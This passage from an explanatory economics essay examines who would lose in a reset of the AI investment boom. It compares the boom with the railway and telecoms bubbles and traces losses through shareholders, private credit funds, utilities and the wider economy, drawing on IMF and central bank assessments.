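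Investors were still undecided about software in early December. On 30 November the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10% and 8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The next day Rubrik, which sells data-protection software, reported better results than expected but fell more than 13% because its forecasts disappointed investors. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that Okta, which manages logins, fell 4.6% for the same reason.

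A reset might help these companies. Bain notes that many of their new AI rivals depend on investors' money rather than cash from operations, so some would disappear if that funding stopped. But Anthropic, whose product set off the panic, probably wouldn't be one of them.

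## Who would lose in a reset, and what would remain

A reset would hurt shareholders first. The damage to others would depend mostly on how much borrowed money had gone into the data centres and whether anyone still wanted them afterwards.

### Industrial and financial bubbles

At a conference in Turin in October 2025, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and still one of its largest shareholders, called the AI boom an "industrial" bubble, in which many investors lose money but society keeps the inventions they paid for. He thinks financial bubbles, by contrast, are simply bad. In Ferriss's paraphrase, the 2008 bubble was financial and the internet boom of the late 1990s was industrial.

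Gurley answered by bringing up circular deals, which he said nobody who wanted "crisp, clean accounting" would make. He didn't explain the connection, but presumably he meant that such deals give a boom in useful equipment the weaknesses of a financial boom, because trouble at one company spreads to the others.

A boom can be both "industrial" and "financial" in Bezos's terms, because the first describes what the money bought and the second describes how people paid for it. Even the American housing boom left behind millions of usable houses.

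The immediate harm seems to depend more on whether people bought with borrowed money. The Nasdaq's fall from 2000 to 2002 wiped out about $5 trillion, and the American economy barely shrank. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put expected losses on American home loans at less than $600 billion, yet the recession that followed was the worst since the 1930s. An investor who buys $100 of shares with her own money loses $50 if they halve, and nobody else loses anything. A bank that buys $100 of mortgages with $5 of its own money and $95 of borrowed money is insolvent once the mortgages fall by 6%, and its lenders all want their money back at once.

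### Railways and telecoms

Two earlier booms left useful assets behind, but builders paid for them differently.

| | British railways, 1845–50 | American telecoms, 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About £170 million | More than $500 billion |
| As a share of one year's national output | More than a quarter | About 5% |
| Main source of money | Shares, paid for in instalments | Debt |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds | More than 80% for communications technology |
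| Defaults | Few | At least 23 bankruptcies by mid-2002 |
| Use at the end of the boom | About 70 million passenger journeys in 1850 | Less than 5% of the fibre in use |
| Later use | More than 300 million journeys in 1870 | Video and cloud traffic from the mid-2000s |

British investors in the 1840s typically paid a 10% deposit on a railway share and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Someone with £200 could therefore sign up for £2,000 of shares, and many who did couldn't pay the rest. These payments drained money from the rest of the economy and, together with bad harvests and the failure of grain traders, helped cause a banking crisis in October 1847. But the law limited how much railways could borrow, so shareholders bore most of the losses. Companies abandoned about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorized, but they built more than 6,000 miles of the rest, and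 trains still use much of it.

American telecoms companies relied on lenders. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 with $41 billion of debt, and its bondholders got back about 36 cents on the dollar. The telecoms boom also had circular deals. The equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend the phone company Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment, and Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Other companies swapped network capacity, and some booked the swaps as revenue.

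So Ferriss's example of a good bubble also had the circular deals that Gurley dislikes. Those deals made suppliers lose money along with their customers, but the fibre was still useful. Bankruptcy even helped to put it to use, because an owner who buys a network cheaply can make money at prices that would have ruined the people who built it. Global Crossing owed $12 billion when it failed, and in 2003 a Singaporean company bought about 62% of it for $250 million.

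The AI boom is closer in size to the railway boom. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) ("The IMF works through three endings to the AI boom") cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is about 3.6% of national output a year, or a quarter of one year's output in total, five times the figure for telecoms. The article ranks this above railway spending, which may be true for American railways, but Britain spent about 7% of its output on railways in 1847 alone.

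### What the data centres would leave behind

Much less of this money is going into things that last, because most of it buys chips and other computing equipment. Suppose that demand takes five years to recover after a crash and that every asset loses value evenly over its working life.

| $100 spent on | Assumed working life | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Railway track and bridges | 50 years | $90 |
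| Optical fibre | 25 years | $80 |
| Data centre: $80 of chips and $20 of building and power | 6 years for chips, 30 for the rest | $30 |
| The same data centre, if chips last three years | 3 years for chips, 30 for the rest | $17 |

Old fibre also became more useful over time, because engineers learned to send far more data down the same strand by replacing the equipment at each end. The owner of an old AI chip can't upgrade it and has to buy a new one.

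This makes demand over the next few years more important for AI than early demand was for railways or telecoms. But the table is too pessimistic if people would use cheap computing straight away. Most of the fibre was unused because nobody yet had enough data to send, whereas AI customers already use more computing whenever its price falls. If expensive credit caused a crash while demand was still growing, somebody would want to rent the chips the next day, though at a lower price.

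The buildings and their power supply would be worth keeping in either case. Electricity is already harder to get than chips in parts of the United States, so someone would probably buy a site with a working grid connection even if everything inside it is obsolete.

### Who owns the risk

Ordinary savers own a lot of AI-related stock through index funds, including the kind of S&P 500 fund that Gurley recommended to them. The Magnificent Seven make up about a third of that index, so if they lost half their value and the other shares didn't move, the fund would fall by about 17%.

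People who bought into private startups through special purpose vehicles could lose everything. Gurley told Ferriss that most venture-backed companies end up worth nothing, which often surprises amateurs but not professionals. He also warned that buyers used to the stock market assume someone has audited a startup's accounts, but that in private companies "it's super loosey-goosey".

Employees depend on the same company for their wages and savings, and they can owe tax on gains that later vanish. Suppose an American engineer uses options to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each when they are worth $50 each. Under the alternative minimum tax, she may owe up to 28% of the $490,000 difference, or about $137,000, even though she has sold nothing. If the shares drop to $5 before she can sell, her tax bill is nearly three times the $50,000 her shares are worth. Many technology workers faced tax bills like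 this after 2000, and Congress later passed a law to help some of them.

Bondholders are taking on more of the risk each year. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank of England counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026 by the start of October. The Bank later estimated that the hyperscalers alone would sell more than $305 billion of bonds this year, or about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A pension fund that tracks the bond market will buy some of these bonds whether or not its managers believe in AI.

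These bonds are much safer than CoreWeave's, since hyperscalers can easily pay the interest. Bondholders could still lose money if they had to sell early. If investors demanded 6% instead of 5% on a ten-year bond, its price would fall by about 7%.

Towns and electricity customers can lose without having invested. A utility may build substations and power lines for a data centre and plan to recover the cost over decades. If the developer abandons the site after two years, the utility will usually try to recover the rest from its other customers. To address this, Ohio's regulator ruled in 2025 that large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Developers then cut their requests from 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the original requests were evidently speculative, which fits Gurley's account of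 interlopers. The rule doesn't replace the property tax or construction jobs that a town was counting on.

### One missed rent payment

Losses are harder to trace when a lender has borrowed too. Suppose a developer builds a $1 billion data centre with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan at 7%. A neocloud installs its own chips in the building and pays rent that comes to $90 million a year after costs. That covers the $56 million of annual interest and leaves $34 million to repay the loan and give the developer a return.

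The loan comes from a private credit fund, which lends directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. The fund raised $500 million of the $800 million from insurers and pension funds and borrowed the other $300 million from a bank, which has first claim on whatever the loan brings in.

Then the neocloud stops paying rent. The developer covers six months of interest from its reserve, then defaults, and the fund takes the building. The best new tenant will pay only $45 million a year. A buyer who wants a 9% return will therefore pay $45 million ÷ 0.09, or $500 million, for a building that was worth $1 billion at the old rent.

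| Who paid | Put in | Gets back | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $200 million | Nothing | 100% |
| Insurers and pension funds | $500 million | $200 million | 60% |
| Bank | $300 million | $300 million | None |

The bank is safe because the others lose first, but by protecting itself it can still spread the trouble to other borrowers. Suppose it lends the fund no more than 37.5% of the value of the fund's loans. Once the fund marks this loan down to $600 million, the limit falls to $225 million and the fund must quickly repay $75 million. It may have to sell loans it made to, say, a chain of dental clinics, or refuse to lend the clinics any more. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a post on the IMF's blog, warns of a related danger. Many of these funds have promised companies money on demand, and in a squeeze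 the companies would ask for it just as the funds were running short.

The neocloud's own lenders have a claim on its chips, which are worth little without a building and power. The building is also worth less without a tenant who has chips, so both groups of lenders would do best by keeping the site running. But they may spend months arguing over how to share the reduced income while the chips lose value.

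Applied Digital is a developer with CoreWeave as a tenant, and it owes about $111 million a year in interest on the loan it took out in June. Where a hyperscaler has guaranteed the rent, as Alphabet has for some data centres, the hyperscaler would bear the loss if the tenant stopped paying.

### How much AI investment adds to American growth

The wider economy would also lose the spending on AI. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in February 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

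Most of the gap comes from imports. Economists calculate a country's output (GDP) as

GDP = C + I + G + X – M

where C is what households spend, I is investment, G is what the government buys, X is exports and M is imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of it goes on foreign chips and servers, I rises by $100 billion and M by $60 billion. American output rises by only $40 billion, and the other $60 billion counts as output in places such as Taiwan and South Korea. Furman's figure counts the whole $100 billion. It also includes plenty of computers and software that have nothing to do with AI, so it is much too high as a measure of what AI adds to the American economy.

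A reset also looks less dangerous for the United States if much of the AI spending goes to imports. Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose AI investment equals 3% of American output and falls by a third in a year. If 60% of it is spent on imports, the direct loss to American output is about 0.4%. Foreign suppliers lose sales worth 0.6% of American output, a large loss for a small country.

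Asian exporters have a lot to lose. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year before, 凤凰网 reports. The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026, slightly above its July forecast, and Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that AI investment is largely responsible. The IMF raised its forecasts most for suppliers of AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. According to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

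Americans would probably suffer more from falling share prices than from the lost construction. In 2025 households owned about $51 trillion of shares, directly or through funds. A 20% fall would cost them about $10 trillion. If they cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a fairly standard assumption, spending would drop by $300 billion, or about 1% of American output. Together with the 0.4% from lower investment, that would remove more than half of the 2.3% growth the IMF expects in 2027.

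### What the IMF and the central banks expect

In October the IMF published three scenarios for AI. In the worst one, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The IMF stressed that this isn't a forecast and didn't say which scenario was most likely.

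The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027, so a fall of 1.3 points would leave growth of 2.1%. That is somewhat worse than in 2001, when the world economy grew by about 2.5%, and far better than in 2009, when it shrank slightly. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, made a gloomier estimate for the United States in October 2025. She estimated that if share prices fell as far as they did after 2000, American households would lose more than $20 trillion, foreign investors more than $15 trillion, and American growth would be about two points lower.

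Kurtenbach notes that the IMF already assumes in its baseline that AI demand will moderate. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, thinks some turbulence will be hard to avoid, even if the benefits eventually arrive, because people expect them too soon.

Vamvakidis and Wu are particularly worried about circular deals. The IMF reviewed 14 of them made since 2023, in which companies received about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt in return for promising $1.4 trillion of future revenue. More than two-thirds of this funding is debt, which supports Gurley's objection on one important point. If one of the funded companies got into trouble, its shareholders couldn't absorb all the losses as easily as the shareholders of Britain's railways did.

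The Bank of England has become more worried as the borrowing has grown. In *All chips in!* (October 2025), its staff asked whether a fall in AI shares would matter for the financial system at all. In its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025), the Bank expected outside investors and lenders to provide about half of the money for AI infrastructure, mostly as debt. Total spending is likely to top $5 trillion, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, so their share would be at least $2.5 trillion. By 26 November 2026, the Bank was calling the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one place had become more likely to spread to others. But it found that the autumn's swings in share and bond prices had done little damage to other markets, and that British finance had coped well (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

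American banks could probably survive a large fall in share prices. The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test assumed that share prices halved, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks tested would have lost about $550 billion in total, but all of them would have stayed above their minimum capital. In the IMF's latest general test of banks worldwide, however, banks holding 22% of global banking assets fell below their regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier. Neither test was about AI, and both covered only banks, but insurers, pension funds and private credit funds would probably take many of the losses on data centres. The $3 trillion of obligations that the Federal Reserve found outside reported debt suggests that regulators are still working out who owes what.

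Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in October that there might be bumps in the short run but that AI would let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation.

Governments and central banks may find it harder to cushion a fall than they did in 2001. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, but in December 2026 traders expected it to raise rates because of inflation. Governments also owe much more than they did then. Pension funds can't count on government bonds to make up for losses on shares. The IMF observed that both fell together in the United States, Japan, the euro area and Britain after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026. An AI crash would reduce inflation by cutting demand for chips, electricity and builders, so the Federal Reserve would probably be able to lower rates eventually, though this would be harder if oil still cost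 more than $100 a barrel.
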